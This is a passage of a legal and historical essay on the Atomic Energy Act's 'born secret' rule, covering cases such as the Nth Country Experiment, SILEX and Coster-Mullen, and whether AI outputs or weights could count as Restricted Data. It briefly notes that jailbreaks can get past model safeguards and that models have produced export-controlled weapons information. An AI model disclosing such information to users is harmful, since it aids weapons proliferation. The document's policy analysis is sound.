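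It was harder to stop the physicists from learning from the people around them. A committee of laboratory staff supervised the work but communicated with the physicists only in writing, because the managers feared that an experienced designer who read a draft in front of them might give away the answer with a raised eyebrow.

The physicists also needed security clearances, although they were not supposed to see any secrets. Any design they produced would itself be Restricted Data, so they could not have kept their own work without clearances.

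The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but the physicists, working part-time, took three. They had a rough design by the end of 1965 and a complete draft report in December 1966, and the project ended with a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. They had chosen the harder of the wartime project's two approaches, partly because they found it more interesting. Two reviewers pointed out that a real government might care more about quick results than about an appealing problem. The physicists believed that their design was credible without a real test, but they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one.

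Dobson and Selden then spent months briefing officials in Washington and at other laboratories. They didn't learn whether the bomb would have worked until after their last briefing at Livermore. James Frank, the veteran designer who edited the final report, told them it "would have made a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima explosion.

This result does not show that anyone with access to a library could have done the same. When an official asked whether any three physicists would have succeeded, Frank suggested not. The laboratory hired selectively, and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Their isolation was also imperfect, since the final report has a section on possible security leaks they noticed at the laboratory and in print. The Energy Department still withholds the details. A country with a finished design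 must also produce the nuclear material to build a bomb.

At the time, the laboratory classified everything about the experiment except that the physicists used public sources and that they succeeded. The department has since released more, but it still withholds the bibliography. A reader could find every public item on that list elsewhere, so the secret must lie in the selection. This is the compilation argument from the *Progressive* case, and it is more persuasive here because a team had used these sources successfully and expert designers had checked the result. The list would therefore spare a reader much of the work of telling good sources from bad ones. The National Security Archive accepts that design information deserves special protection, but thinks the reviewers probably cut too much from a second report, on the briefings, and has appealed.

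### The centrifuge companies

While the Livermore physicists were at work, the Commission was deciding how to handle American companies that wanted to develop the gas centrifuge. Since 1961 its access rules had covered a company's own centrifuge results as well as the government's. By 1964 the Commission's contractors were well ahead of private industry, and its staff wanted to stop sharing the government's data. The staff also considered forbidding any private person to pass on or receive secret centrifuge information, but rejected the idea because it would raise "in the sharpest focus" the question of whether the government was taking private property without due process or compensation. Hewlett's history for the House Committee on Government Operations quotes this remark from the Commission's files.

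The staff instead drafted a rule requiring a permit for anyone who wanted to share "Private Restricted Data". Wayne Barrett, a lawyer at the Justice Department, objected in 1965. He thought Congress would have said so explicitly if it had meant to take a step as drastic as controlling private research. He also read the clearance provisions as implying that the Commission could restrict only people who had signed a contract or held a license. The Commission's lawyer, Franklin Parks, conceded that these arguments had "substantial merit" but replied that Barrett had overlooked the public mood of 1946.

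The Justice Department eventually agreed to accept the rule if the Commission removed its references to criminal penalties. When the Commission published a draft in 1967, the New York City Bar Association's committee on atomic energy called the definition of Restricted Data "fragile support" for such a limit on private people, and also thought the rule was unconstitutional. The American Civil Liberties Union called it a prior restraint. Parks and his colleagues tried to answer the critics with narrower definitions, but other staff members complained that these left loopholes. In January 1969 the commissioners sent the legal questions out for another study, and never issued the rule.

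In the mid-to-late 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission asked four companies to stop their private centrifuge research, and according to Quist all four complied. The companies had started with access permits that already bound them to the Commission's secrecy rules, and the government owned the country's huge enrichment plants. A company that wanted to stay in the nuclear business had little reason to sue. The episode shows how much influence the Commission had over the industry, but it did not test whether the law covers a firm that has never dealt with the government.

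### KMS Fusion and the patent office

Late in 1969 KMS Industries, a Michigan research company, consulted the Commission about its work on controlled fusion. It was exploring whether lasers could set off fusion reactions in small pellets of fuel. Because the research also had possible uses in weapon design, the Commission believed that a private company was again producing information that was secret from birth.

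The abandoned rule would have covered KMS. Without it, the Commission went back to negotiating no-cost contracts, as it had in the 1950s. Under these contracts, a company accepts the secrecy rules and the government pays nothing. The Commission's lawyers had criticized this method only two years earlier, arguing that a government should issue rules that apply equally to everyone and that bargaining with each company "seems an inappropriate method of governing". But a contract bound a company by its own promise, so the Commission didn't have to settle what the Act meant by "all data", the question that had defeated the rule.

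The government could also restrict inventors through the patent system. Keith Brueckner, a physicist who worked for the company's fusion business, KMS Fusion, applied in July 1970 for a patent on fuel pellets. The Commission considered the application Restricted Data, and that October the Patent Office issued a secrecy order, which it did not lift until 1974. A patent examiner then rejected the claims under a law that forbids patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons. The Energy Department sided with Brueckner. In June 1980, almost ten years after he applied, an appeals court ruled that the ban did not apply because the pellets also had peaceful uses.

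The Atomic Energy Act requires anyone who makes an invention useful in producing or using atomic energy either to apply for a patent or to send the Energy Department a full description within six months. The Patent Office shows the department such applications, so the department learns of the invention either way. In 1980 the department was sponsoring secrecy orders on 76 privately owned applications, and such orders lasted eleven years on average. Inventors could ask for compensation, but only two of the 40 applications that the department's compensation board had ever considered included claims over a secrecy order. The board rejected one, and the government settled the other for $120,000.

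### SILEX

In the best-documented private case, Michael Goldsworthy and Horst Struve of Silex Systems in Sydney, Australia, invented a way to enrich uranium with lasers, known as SILEX, in the 1990s. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) dates the work to 1992. The American enrichment company USEC acquired the process, which was reputedly cheaper than existing methods. This made it attractive for producing power station fuel, but also worried people trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

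On June 26, 2001, the Energy Department announced that it had classified some of this information as Restricted Data, the first use of its 1998 rule on privately held information. *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), an issue of the Federation's government secrecy newsletter, Secrecy News, reports that an official described the process as "non-adversarial" and that the owners did not contest it.

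The owners had good reasons to cooperate. The United States and Australia signed an agreement in May 2000 so that the company could develop the technology in America, and both governments classified it in June 2001, according to the company's account in *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology*. An American decision alone could not have bound the inventors in Sydney to secrecy. The business continued after classification, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later licensed General Electric-Hitachi to build a plant in North Carolina using the process, over the objections of arms control groups, as FAS reported. In 2016 Global Laser Enrichment, the company formed to commercialize SILEX, agreed to buy more than 200,000 metric tons of depleted uranium from the Energy Department as raw material.

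Global Laser Enrichment's *The Evolution of Laser Enrichment and Formation of GLE* describes SILEX as the only privately owned technology classified under American law. The Federation of American Scientists once made a similar claim, but Secrecy News withdrew it after hearing from two officials. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, who directed the Energy Department's Office of Classification, remembered at least one other case, which also involved laser enrichment. Bryan Siebert, a former director, recalled that long before SILEX, the government had considered some of KMS Fusion's technology classified. He also warned that Wikipedia's account of the KMS case was "inaccurate in many ways".

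Weston-Dawkes added that officials had often approached private researchers about work that might need classifying. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission published a notice telling "any person" working on isotope separation, the process used to enrich uranium, to inform the commission once they had shown that a method worked. SILEX is unusual mainly because the 1998 rule required the department to announce its decision. Before that, an inventor and an official could settle the matter privately, so there may have been more cases than anyone outside the government knows of.

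### Phillips and Rotow

Some of these people were students, who had no access permits and no technology to sell. The most famous is John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who used public sources to write a term paper in 1976 on the design of an atomic bomb. There is only weak evidence that the government classified the paper, although popular accounts often say it did. In 1980 Representative Paul McCloskey of California added his own views to the House Committee's report, including a list of people whose writings the Energy Department had recently classified. The list covers six government-employed scientists, Hansen, and the Harvard student Dimitri Rotow, but not Phillips.

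The omission proves little by itself, since McCloskey did not claim that the list was complete. But Phillips was already well known, and his case would have been a good example for McCloskey's attack on the classification of private work. The popular claim may also confuse a paper that is born secret with one that an official has read and classified.

According to McCloskey, Rotow found a government document on the design of a weapon in the public library at Los Alamos in May 1978 and wrote a paper about it, which the Energy Department classified. A year later, Rotow copied another report there while doing research for the American Civil Liberties Union. This was one of the mistakenly declassified reports that *The Progressive* used against the injunction. A librarian watching Rotow discovered the mistake.

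Rotow drew on government documents that any visitor could read, so his work was not strictly independent derivation. Energy Department officials apparently believed that he, like Morland and Hansen, must have had help from an insider. The Justice Department prosecuted none of the three.

It is unclear what classifying a student's paper achieves. Energy Department witnesses told the House committee that the Act does not prohibit private citizens from merely possessing Restricted Data. It also does not require them to submit manuscripts before publication. Classification probably serves mainly as a legal warning, like the ones Judge Warren noted in the *Progressive* case, which could help prosecutors meet the knowledge requirement.

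### John Coster-Mullen

John Coster-Mullen went further than either student, and the government let him publish. He had no college education and worked as a commercial photographer and later as a truck driver. He spent nearly thirty years reconstructing the two bombs that the United States dropped on Japan in 1945. The government has never released their engineering specifications, according to History News Network's *A truck driver uncovers secrets about the first nuclear bombs*.

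The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History describes his sources as interviews with people who had worked on the bombs, documents he requested from the government, and his own calculations. He also studied declassified photographs and once put a small camera inside a surviving bomb casing in a museum. He self-published the results in a book, *Atom Bombs*, and kept adding to it until shortly before his death in 2021.

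In his obituary *In Memoriam*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2021) called the technical account in Coster-Mullen's book "unparalleled", and he used the book as a reference. Coster-Mullen's best-known finding was that other writers had been wrong for decades about how part of the Hiroshima bomb fitted together. Wellerstein first treated this as speculation, but years later he found a document from July 1945 that convinced him. The finding was not wholly independent, since the main idea came from Harlow Russ, a veteran of the wartime project.

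Wellerstein groups Coster-Mullen with Morland and Hansen as "secret seekers", people strongly driven to learn nuclear secrets. But he thought Coster-Mullen cared much less than Morland about the politics of secrecy and mainly wanted to prove himself as a researcher. The government never prosecuted Coster-Mullen, and he was even invited to speak at nuclear weapons laboratories.

Officials have not explained why they left him alone. The age of the designs probably helped, and a jury would have struggled to see an admirer of the men who built the bombs as someone trying to injure the United States. A lawsuit would also have publicly confirmed that the drawings were accurate. MPR News' *North Korea designed a nuke. So did this truck driver* (2017) reports that several former weapons designers, asked whether the drawings were accurate, would not comment publicly.

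### Why officials say "no comment"

Those designers were following a long-standing practice. The House committee said in 1980 that the Energy Department's rules barred government weapons experts from publicly confirming or denying the accuracy of any article on weapon design that was in the open literature or might soon appear there, even if the article was nonsense.

Suppose three writers publish three different explanations of how some part of a weapon works, and only one is right. A foreign engineer has to investigate all three. If an American official confirms the correct one, the engineer can ignore the other two. Denials are almost as useful. If officials reject the two wrong explanations and decline to discuss the third, they have revealed that it is correct. Officials can avoid this only by refusing to discuss any of them.

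In the appeals court decision that Warren relied on in June 1979, the judges similarly reasoned that readers know a reporter's guess may be wrong but will believe an official in a position to know. Confirming a guess therefore discloses information even when the whole guess is already in print. The Livermore managers had applied the same reasoning when they limited their physicists to written messages.

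When an official classifies a private paper, its author learns that it contains something real. Hansen's design contest relied on this, since the winner would be the first entrant whose design the government classified. An editor who is asked for cuts learns even more, namely which sentences matter. The SILEX announcement revealed much less because it named the process but withheld the details, though competitors still learned that the American government thought the process worth protecting.

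The government broke its own rule in the *Progressive* case, when Secretary of Defense Harold Brown and Jack Rosengren, a weapons consultant to the Energy Department, supported Morland's account in public affidavits. Physicists from Livermore and Argonne told the House committee that the affidavits were a serious breach of security. The Energy Department had already said it checked Rosengren's affidavit with the Justice Department and found it unclassified.

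The rule is hard on conscientious authors because they can be punished under the Act for disclosing the wrong paragraph, but the officials who know which paragraph is dangerous cannot safely point to it. McCloskey accepted that the department could not review private manuscripts "without losing their ability to perform their basic job", and concluded that there might be no government remedy.

### Where the government had leverage

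| Case | Who did the work | What the government used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nth Country Experiment, 1964–67 | Three physicists at Livermore | Clearances and employment | Most of the design is still secret |
| Gas centrifuges, 1960s | Four companies | Access permits, then a request to stop | The companies stopped |
| Laser fusion, from 1969 | KMS and Brueckner | No-cost contract; patent secrecy order | The order ended after four years |
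| Term paper, 1976 | Phillips | No confirmed action | No prosecution |
| Weapon paper, 1978 | Rotow | Classification | No prosecution |
| Hydrogen bomb articles, 1979 | Morland and Hansen | Court orders against publication | Both appeared in print; no prosecution |
| SILEX, 2001 | Silex Systems | Negotiation, then classification | The owners agreed and continued the work |
| The 1945 bombs, 1990s–2021 | Coster-Mullen | Silence | The book stayed on sale |

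The companies did as the government asked because they needed its data, patents, licenses or access to its market. They could also make money from a technology while keeping the details secret, and secrecy may even have suited them because it kept those details from competitors. Phillips, Rotow, Morland, Hansen and Coster-Mullen needed none of these things from the government. For a writer, keeping the information secret means giving up the whole project, so the government had little to offer in return.

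The government had far more power over scientists on its own payroll. Hugh DeWitt, one of the Livermore physicists who supported *The Progressive*, wrote three affidavits for the court. In December 1979 the laboratory began to investigate whether he had mishandled classified information, including in one of those affidavits. A month later its security manager noted that the Energy Department had reportedly since declassified the information, which some people thought would make a prosecution harder. McCloskey warned that such treatment would drive the best scientists away from government work.

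At the House hearings in March 1980, officials from the Justice Department and the FBI indicated that they had little hope of convicting private citizens under the Act, because they would have to prove to twelve jurors, beyond reasonable doubt, that the author met the knowledge requirement. Representative Bob Wilson, the senior Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, considered the law adequate and accused the authorities of being reluctant to enforce it. McCloskey asked Eric Fygi, a lawyer for the Energy Department, whether the department relied mainly on threatening to use the law rather than on using it. "That may very well be true," Fygi answered, though he denied that this was a deliberate policy.

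None of the people in the table faced criminal charges, and it seems no one has ever been convicted for purely independent work. The Act has been more useful against insiders. Jonathan Toebbe, a Navy nuclear engineer who tried to sell submarine reactor secrets to a foreign country, pleaded guilty in 2022 to conspiring to communicate Restricted Data. In that case the government did not have to argue about who owns a private person's ideas.

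In 1980 McCloskey introduced a bill in Congress that would have excluded lawfully published data, and anything derived from it, from the definition of Restricted Data. The bill would also have required prosecutors of private citizens to prove a specific intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Congress adopted neither change.

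## The case for applying the nuclear rule to AI outputs

The born secret rule failed against Howard Morland and Charles Hansen partly because neither needed anything from the government. AI companies are easier to control. Only a few run the most capable models, officials know where to find them, and some already supply the Pentagon. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, to deny every foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The order probably rested on export law, and it concerned hacking, not nuclear weapons. Still, the government stopped both models in an evening, when it had needed more than a week to stop one magazine article.

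In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Kylie Zhang and Princeton professor Peter Henderson argue that the Atomic Energy Act already covers some of what AI models write. A more ambitious proposal is for Congress to create a similar category of secrets for other dangerous knowledge, including research on AI itself.

### Can a chatbot's answer be Restricted Data?

The Act defines Restricted Data by its subject, not its author, so Zhang and Henderson see no reason to exempt an AI model. They think a model that explained how to build a nuclear weapon might well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it had pieced the answer together from public sources. They compare this to Morland's article, which also combined public information into something new. They add that the energy secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to examine a suspect model's outputs.

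Models can already produce other kinds of controlled technical information. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers on several categories of military equipment covered by export law, with help from an expert who had made export-control assessments for the State Department. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* reports that every model produced information that the law would probably control in at least one category. The testers asked plain questions and used no tricks, but they did not build anything to check the answers.

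Export law exempts information that is already public. The article argues that this exemption often won't help an AI company, because a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that appears in none of its sources, and because an answer to one user is not a publication. The Atomic Energy Act has no such exemption, so Zhang and Henderson have an easier case to make.

Zhang and Henderson's precedents are weaker than their reading of the statute. Judge Warren found that one of Morland's three concepts was not public at all, and the appeals court vacated his order. They also say that the government classified John Aristotle Phillips's student paper, but there is little evidence that it did. Officials have doubted since 1947 that Congress meant "all data" to include private work.

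The Energy Department's regulation is harder to apply to AI in practice. The August 2026 text in eCFR's *Title 10* says the secretary's procedure for private information covers what is "privately generated by persons in the United States". An AI model is not a person, so a lawyer could argue that the procedure does not apply to its answers, or that the user generated them. The secretary could not rule on every chatbot answer, but could classify a piece of information once and apply that decision to any model that later produced it. The public notice of that decision would have to protect both national security and the private party's interests, under the regulation as reproduced in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.1045.90*. The notice would presumably not name the model, since that would tell users where to look.

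When the department has already declassified a subject area, its own rules also bar its classification director from making new information in that area Restricted Data if the information is already widespread in the open literature. This limit would protect many AI answers that only repeat published work. The subpart of the regulation that assigns the department's classification powers does not mention AI, so developers have to guess how the department would apply those powers to AI outputs.

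Guessing is hard because a developer without clearances cannot tell a correct answer about weapon design from a plausible mistake, but an official could. The department's no-comment rule applies to the open literature, which does not include answers a developer obtains while testing an unreleased model. The department could therefore review such answers confidentially, which it could not safely do for a manuscript about to appear in print.

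### When the model itself might be secret

Zhang and Henderson go further and suggest that an open-weight model could itself be born secret. If the public can retrieve nuclear information from the weights, the whole model, or only the weights responsible for that information, might be Restricted Data from the moment training put the information there. They think a closed model is different, because if its developer can stop it from revealing the information, perhaps only its outputs are secret.

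This distinction is sensible as policy but does not fit the statute well. A drawing of a bomb is Restricted Data even when locked in a safe, because its status depends on its contents, not on who can see it. If weights can contain Restricted Data, a closed model's weights can too. A filter matters to the later question of whether the developer has communicated the data to anyone.

Whether a model counts as Restricted Data also depends on whether it stores the information or could only work it out. A good physicist may be able to derive a secret, but nobody would call the physicist's brain Restricted Data, because the data does not exist until the physicist does the work. By the same reasoning, a model that could derive a design from general physics would not be Restricted Data, but one that had memorized a secret document from its training data could be. Because a model's facts are spread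 across its weights, it is difficult to tell these two models apart, and a developer could not remove the "secret" weights and publish the rest.

The clearest case is a model that the government itself trains on secrets. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan to do this in secure data centers, with the Pentagon keeping ownership of the data. The data would be ordinary classified information, such as surveillance reports, that officials had already classified, so the government would not need the born secret rule to justify keeping the resulting weights secret.

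Zhang and Henderson's strongest point about open-weight models is that no court order can bring the weights back once a developer publishes them. The safeguards that companies add after training are also fairly easy to get past. So they want the government to set thresholds and test models before release, giving priority to open models that may contain nuclear information and to AI systems that can do scientific research on their own. That recommendation makes sense whether or not the weights are legally Restricted Data.

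### Who communicates when a model answers?

The Act punishes a person who communicates Restricted Data, but when the data comes from a chatbot, it isn't obvious who communicated it. Under the U.S. Code, the offense applies to anyone with "possession of, access to, control over" a document, plan, appliance or information "involving or incorporating Restricted Data" who discloses it "to any individual or person". There are three ways to apply these words to a chatbot.

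**The developer communicates.** No court seems to have considered this under the Atomic Energy Act, but export law raises almost the same question. A Just Security article concludes that the company that built the model and gave the user access is the exporter, at least for closed models. The user receives the information, so the user cannot also be its exporter. The company decides which safeguards to install and who gets access. In civil export cases the government does not have to prove intent, so a company could be liable even if a user tricked the model with a prompt designed to defeat its safeguards (a jailbreak).

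On one view, the user is the one who communicates, because the model is a tool, like a calculator. The user chose the question and directed the work, so the answer is the user's product. Nobody has communicated anything until the user shows it to someone else.

The Act's offenses apply to persons, which includes companies but not computer programs. If no employee saw a model's answer or knew that the model could produce it, a court might decide that the company did not disclose anything. That would leave a gap in the law until a person passed the answer on.

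The wording of section 224 favors treating the developer of a closed model as the communicator. It covers people with "access to" or "control over" the information, so a person can commit the offense without having written or understood it. A company whose computers hold the model and send each answer arguably has that control. Even so, the company commits the offense only if it also has reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Unlike export law, section 224 does not impose strict civil liability.

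### What developers have reason to believe

Zhang and Henderson think developers may have supplied the missing proof themselves. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote that it had warned a year earlier that advanced models might pose real chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks within two to three years. It said it now believed those risks were substantially closer. If a model later revealed nuclear secrets, prosecutors could quote the warning. Zhang and Henderson add that Judge Warren appeared to assume the editors had "reason to believe" once he found that the article could do harm.

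The Act requires the company to have reason to believe that particular data "will be utilized" for one of the prohibited purposes. A general warning that models may become dangerous is poor evidence of this because it does not identify the data or the recipient. Warren was also deciding whether to issue a temporary order rather than whether to convict anyone of a crime. And if public warnings made conviction easier, a developer's lawyers would advise against testing for nuclear risks or publishing the results, so the government would learn less about the models it most needed to understand.

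But if the Energy Department specifically warned a developer that its model was giving foreign users a restricted piece of weapons information, and the developer left the model running, the company would find it hard to claim ignorance. Such a warning would let the department use the Act without prosecuting anyone, much as its officials tried to do when they warned the editors of *The Progressive* before suing.

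Government contractors face the lower standard of section 227, which does not require that anyone expected harm. The text in GovInfo's *Disclosure of Restricted Data* covers contractors of any federal agency, even if they did not learn the secret through the contract. Read literally, this includes an AI company that sells office software to a federal agency. The threat to such a company's contracts would matter more than the fine, which is small.

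### One request to an AI agent

Suppose a user in the United States asks an AI agent, a model that can carry out tasks by itself, to write a report on public papers about a technical subject. The agent searches the internet, compares the papers and works out which of several conflicting accounts is right. No single paper contains that conclusion. The Energy Department has never declassified it and would consider it Restricted Data.

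The statute makes the report secret at once, though under the regulation it may not be secret until the secretary signs. If it is secret, who broke the law depends on who communicated it.

| Who communicates | An ordinary user reads the report | The user wanted it for a foreign government |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company, but only if it had reason to believe the data would be used to harm the United States or help another country | The company on the same condition; the user for acquiring the data |
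| User | Nobody, because making Restricted Data is not a crime | The user for attempting to communicate it; the charge of acquiring it is doubtful, since the user made it |
| Nobody | Nobody | The user for acquiring it |

If the user then sends the report to the foreign government, the user has committed the most serious offense in section 224, however the section is read. An ordinary user who posts the report online is in the same position as the student with library books. Prosecutors would have to prove that this user had reason to believe the report would be used for harm, which is difficult if the user did not know the conclusion was secret.

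The company's legal position depends on what it knew. Prosecutors would have very little evidence if nobody at the company noticed the conversation, but they would have more if its automatic filter flagged the conversation and an employee let the agent continue. The agent might also email the report to the user's colleagues without being asked. Neither the company nor the user would have known about the email, but one of them would have transmitted the data, depending on whose act it was.

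Now suppose the user runs an open-weight model on a home computer. The developer published the weights months earlier and had no control over this request, so it could be liable only if publishing the weights had already communicated the secret. That argument fails here because the agent later found the facts in papers on the internet and combined them. The Act restricts data, and the developer released only the ability to produce it. The Act is therefore weakest against open-weight models, which the government would find hardest to recall, unless a court accepts that weights can themselves be Restricted Data.

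### Federal law and the states

If the Act does cover AI outputs, it might also prevent states from regulating them. Zhang and Henderson's example is SB 1047, a bill that the California legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It would have made developers of certain large models liable for mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that their models helped someone create or use. Zhang and Henderson argue that the Act already regulates the nuclear part of this problem and has no savings clause, which would preserve state law. A court might therefore find "field preemption", meaning that federal law covers the subject so completely that states cannot regulate it too.

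That may be right for a state law that defined nuclear secrets or forbade their disclosure, since a state could not sensibly run its own classification system. It is less convincing for a law on compensation. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal control of nuclear safety did not bar a jury from awarding punitive damages under state law against a company that processed plutonium. A law that made developers pay for deaths looks more like that award than like a secrecy rule. The Act covers only nuclear information, so it could not displace a state law's provisions on biological or chemical weapons.

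Congress could settle who regulates AI by passing a general law. In May 2025 the House passed a ban on most state regulation of AI, but Congress dropped it from the final budget bill. LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* describes a second Republican attempt that November. Zhang and Henderson's argument would give the federal government exclusive power without a new law, but over a much narrower subject.

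They are not sure this power is worth using. They write that if ordinary people gain access to models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments might do better to focus on later steps than on the information itself.

### Extending the rule to other dangerous knowledge

The more ambitious argument starts from the fact that no law like the Atomic Energy Act covers the design of a pathogen or the training of a dangerously capable AI system. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) examines two ways Congress might fill this gap for AI. It could require developers to obtain a license before releasing a model, or it could classify advanced AI research. Alex Mark did most of the work during a research fellowship, supervised by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which calls the paper a starting point for later work.

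Classifying AI research and restricting AI outputs are separate policies, and a country could adopt either without the other. A research rule would stop a scientist from publishing a method for building more powerful models, because the method itself is dangerous, but a chatbot could still explain a pathogen. An output rule would stop a finished model from telling a user about weapons. It would not stop AI laboratories from publishing everything they learned about training.

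Mark treats the Act mainly as an administrative precedent. The Act shows how Congress can define a category of secrets in a statute, apply it to universities, private companies and government laboratories, and provide a procedure for releasing information when it is safe. Agencies could use existing administrative, civil and criminal methods of enforcement, but they would need a new statute. Under the "major questions doctrine", courts expect Congress to clearly authorize any agency action of great economic or political importance, and no agency currently has clear authority to classify private AI research.

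An automatic rule is faster than ordinary regulation, and speed matters more for AI than it did for nuclear physics. By Mark's account, the White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review a significant proposal, the public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review of the final rule can take another 90. A model may be out of date by then. Mark suggests that Congress exempt AI rules from most of this process. A born secret rule would avoid the delay altogether for information within its definition, which would be secret before any official had heard of it.

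But the definition would have to be clear enough for researchers to recognize which results they must treat as secret from the moment they produce them. In 1946, Congress was dealing with one project whose contents were already secret. AI research is mostly public, thousands of people do it, and nobody can clearly define which part is dangerous. Mark accepts that regulators need clear standards and advises against a blanket ban on research, which means giving up some of the automatic coverage that makes the nuclear rule fast.

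The strongest reason for accepting these drawbacks is that disclosure is irreversible. A troop movement needs to stay secret only until the troops arrive, but published methods and model weights remain available permanently. This is Judge Warren's "disparity of risk" argument again, and it has the same weakness. Anyone making it has to show that a particular disclosure would probably cause serious harm, not only that the worst imaginable harm would be permanent.

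AI research would also be harder to keep secret than weapon design. A country that learns how to build a bomb still needs materials that are difficult to get, whereas people can do some AI research on a personal computer. Mark argues that this calls for a strong classification system, because without one it would be nearly impossible to monitor compliance. Yet the paper also cites Jack Teixeira, whose leak of Top Secret documents to an online chat group came to light in 2023. If the government can't always keep its own employees from posting secrets, it will struggle to control researchers who never agreed to secrecy.

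### Are code, weights and outputs speech?

The main constitutional objection to both versions of the argument is that the First Amendment protects the information. This objection draws on the encryption cases of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student and wanted to publish it without the export license the government required. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the license requirement was a prior restraint on protected speech. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the court never decided the question again.

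The *Bernstein* opinion protected source code, the form of a program that people write and read, because programmers used it to exchange ideas. It did not extend the same protection to object code, the form a machine runs. Later courts agreed that code can be speech but still let the government regulate what the code does. In 2001 another appeals court upheld a law against software that breaks copy protection, reasoning that code is both expressive and functional. An engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor argued that the code was speech, but in 2008 a federal judge in Arizona refused to dismiss the charges.

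These cases suggest different answers for different parts of an AI system. Engineers read and discuss training algorithms, so Mark thinks the First Amendment probably protects them. Nobody reads billions of weights to learn what another person thinks, and Mark compares them to object code. EFF, the digital rights group that challenged the encryption controls in the 1990s, disagrees. It argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional concerns, because people need these tools to express themselves. That is a good argument against taking a general-purpose model away from everyone, but it is less persuasive as a defense of the weights themselves, which a government could regulate for what they enable a machine to do.

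Outputs are harder to classify because they look exactly like speech. The legal commentator Benjamin Wittes called ChatGPT's output "undeniably speech". The legal scholar Peter Salib rejects that conclusion in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* but describes several theories about whose speech the output might be. Toni Massaro and Helen Norton think existing law does not rule out rights for a sufficiently complex AI. Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo attribute the speech to the programmers, and Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson take a similar view of many common cases. Henderson's two positions are compatible, since a person can commit a crime by saying something that would otherwise be protected.

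Mark prefers to treat an output as the speech of the user, who uses the model to express what they intend to say. The Supreme Court has protected people's right to receive information, even from a foreign propagandist with no rights of its own. So a user could challenge a restriction without proving that the model or its developer was speaking. Mark advises lawmakers to assume that courts will protect outputs, although the Supreme Court has never decided the question.

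Even if the First Amendment protects AI outputs, the government could restrict them because of their content if it had a compelling reason and restricted no more than it needed to. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups even in peaceful methods of resolving disputes, and it did not require proof that an attack was imminent. Mark thinks that a ban on instructions for biological weapons could pass the same test. A narrow rule on weapon designs probably could too. A rule that copied the Act's phrase "all data concerning" would be much less likely to pass, because it would cover harmless answers about power stations as well as dangerous ones about bombs.

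### Is an order against a model a prior restraint?

A secrecy label alone does not restrain anyone's speech in advance. The Pentagon Papers carried such labels, and the government still had to ask a court to stop the newspapers. Asking a court to stop a scientist from publishing a paper on AI would be seeking a classic prior restraint, and the government would have to prove direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Mark doubts that it could do so without hard evidence. The government had such evidence for nuclear weapons in 1979, but Mark thinks it did not have it for AI in 2025. Research classification therefore faces the strictest constitutional test, and it would restrict the papers and algorithms that courts are most likely to protect.

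A licensing system for models is easier to defend. If courts treat it as a restraint on speech, the government would need clear standards, prompt decisions and review by a judge, and would have to justify each refusal. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 had few of these features. Officials sent it as a private letter, and it applied to foreign nationals anywhere. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter cited a rule on military intelligence without explaining which military use the models served.

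The review also gives reasons to doubt that the order had a legal basis, even apart from the First Amendment. Users of a hosted model see its answers but never its weights or source code, and the Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23. It argued, among other things, that Congress had excluded informational materials from the president's emergency economic powers. The department revoked the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

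An order under the Atomic Energy Act would have a firmer basis in one respect, because section 232 expressly allows injunctions. But the injunction against *The Progressive* covered parts of an article that a judge could read. An order to withdraw a model would block every answer it might give, nearly all of them lawful and most unrelated to weapons. A court could more easily defend an order that required the developer only to stop the model from disclosing one specified piece of information, but officials would then have to tell the developer what that information was.

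## The case against making ideas secret by statute

A developer under such an order would at least know what its model must not disclose. Critics have complained since the 1950s that the Atomic Energy Act gives most people no such warning. They also argue that the Act keeps the public from judging weapons policy, encourages officials to withhold too much, and lets the government choose whom to threaten.

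These objections apply even if secrecy is useful. DeVolpi and colleagues accept in *Born Secret* that secrecy can slow the spread of nuclear weapons and hinder terrorists. Their thesis is that secrecy and the democratic process are "fundamentally inconsistent", because secrecy takes a program out of public view and discussion. Anyone who claims a benefit from secrecy must therefore weigh it against the damage to that process. Howard Morland, writing in the *Cardozo Law Review*, compared the born secret rule to a permanent gag order on nuclear ideas.

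### Knowing what is forbidden

Goodale pointed out that Restricted Data needs no stamp to warn whoever picks it up, unlike an ordinary secret document. Its definition is public, but an outsider also needs to know what officials have declassified, which is much harder to find out. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, told Congress in 1957 that only the officials in charge of declassification knew for certain, and that other people "dare not publish an original thought". The House Committee on Government Operations quoted this testimony in 1980 and reprinted Mary Cheh's law review article on the *Progressive* case with its report.

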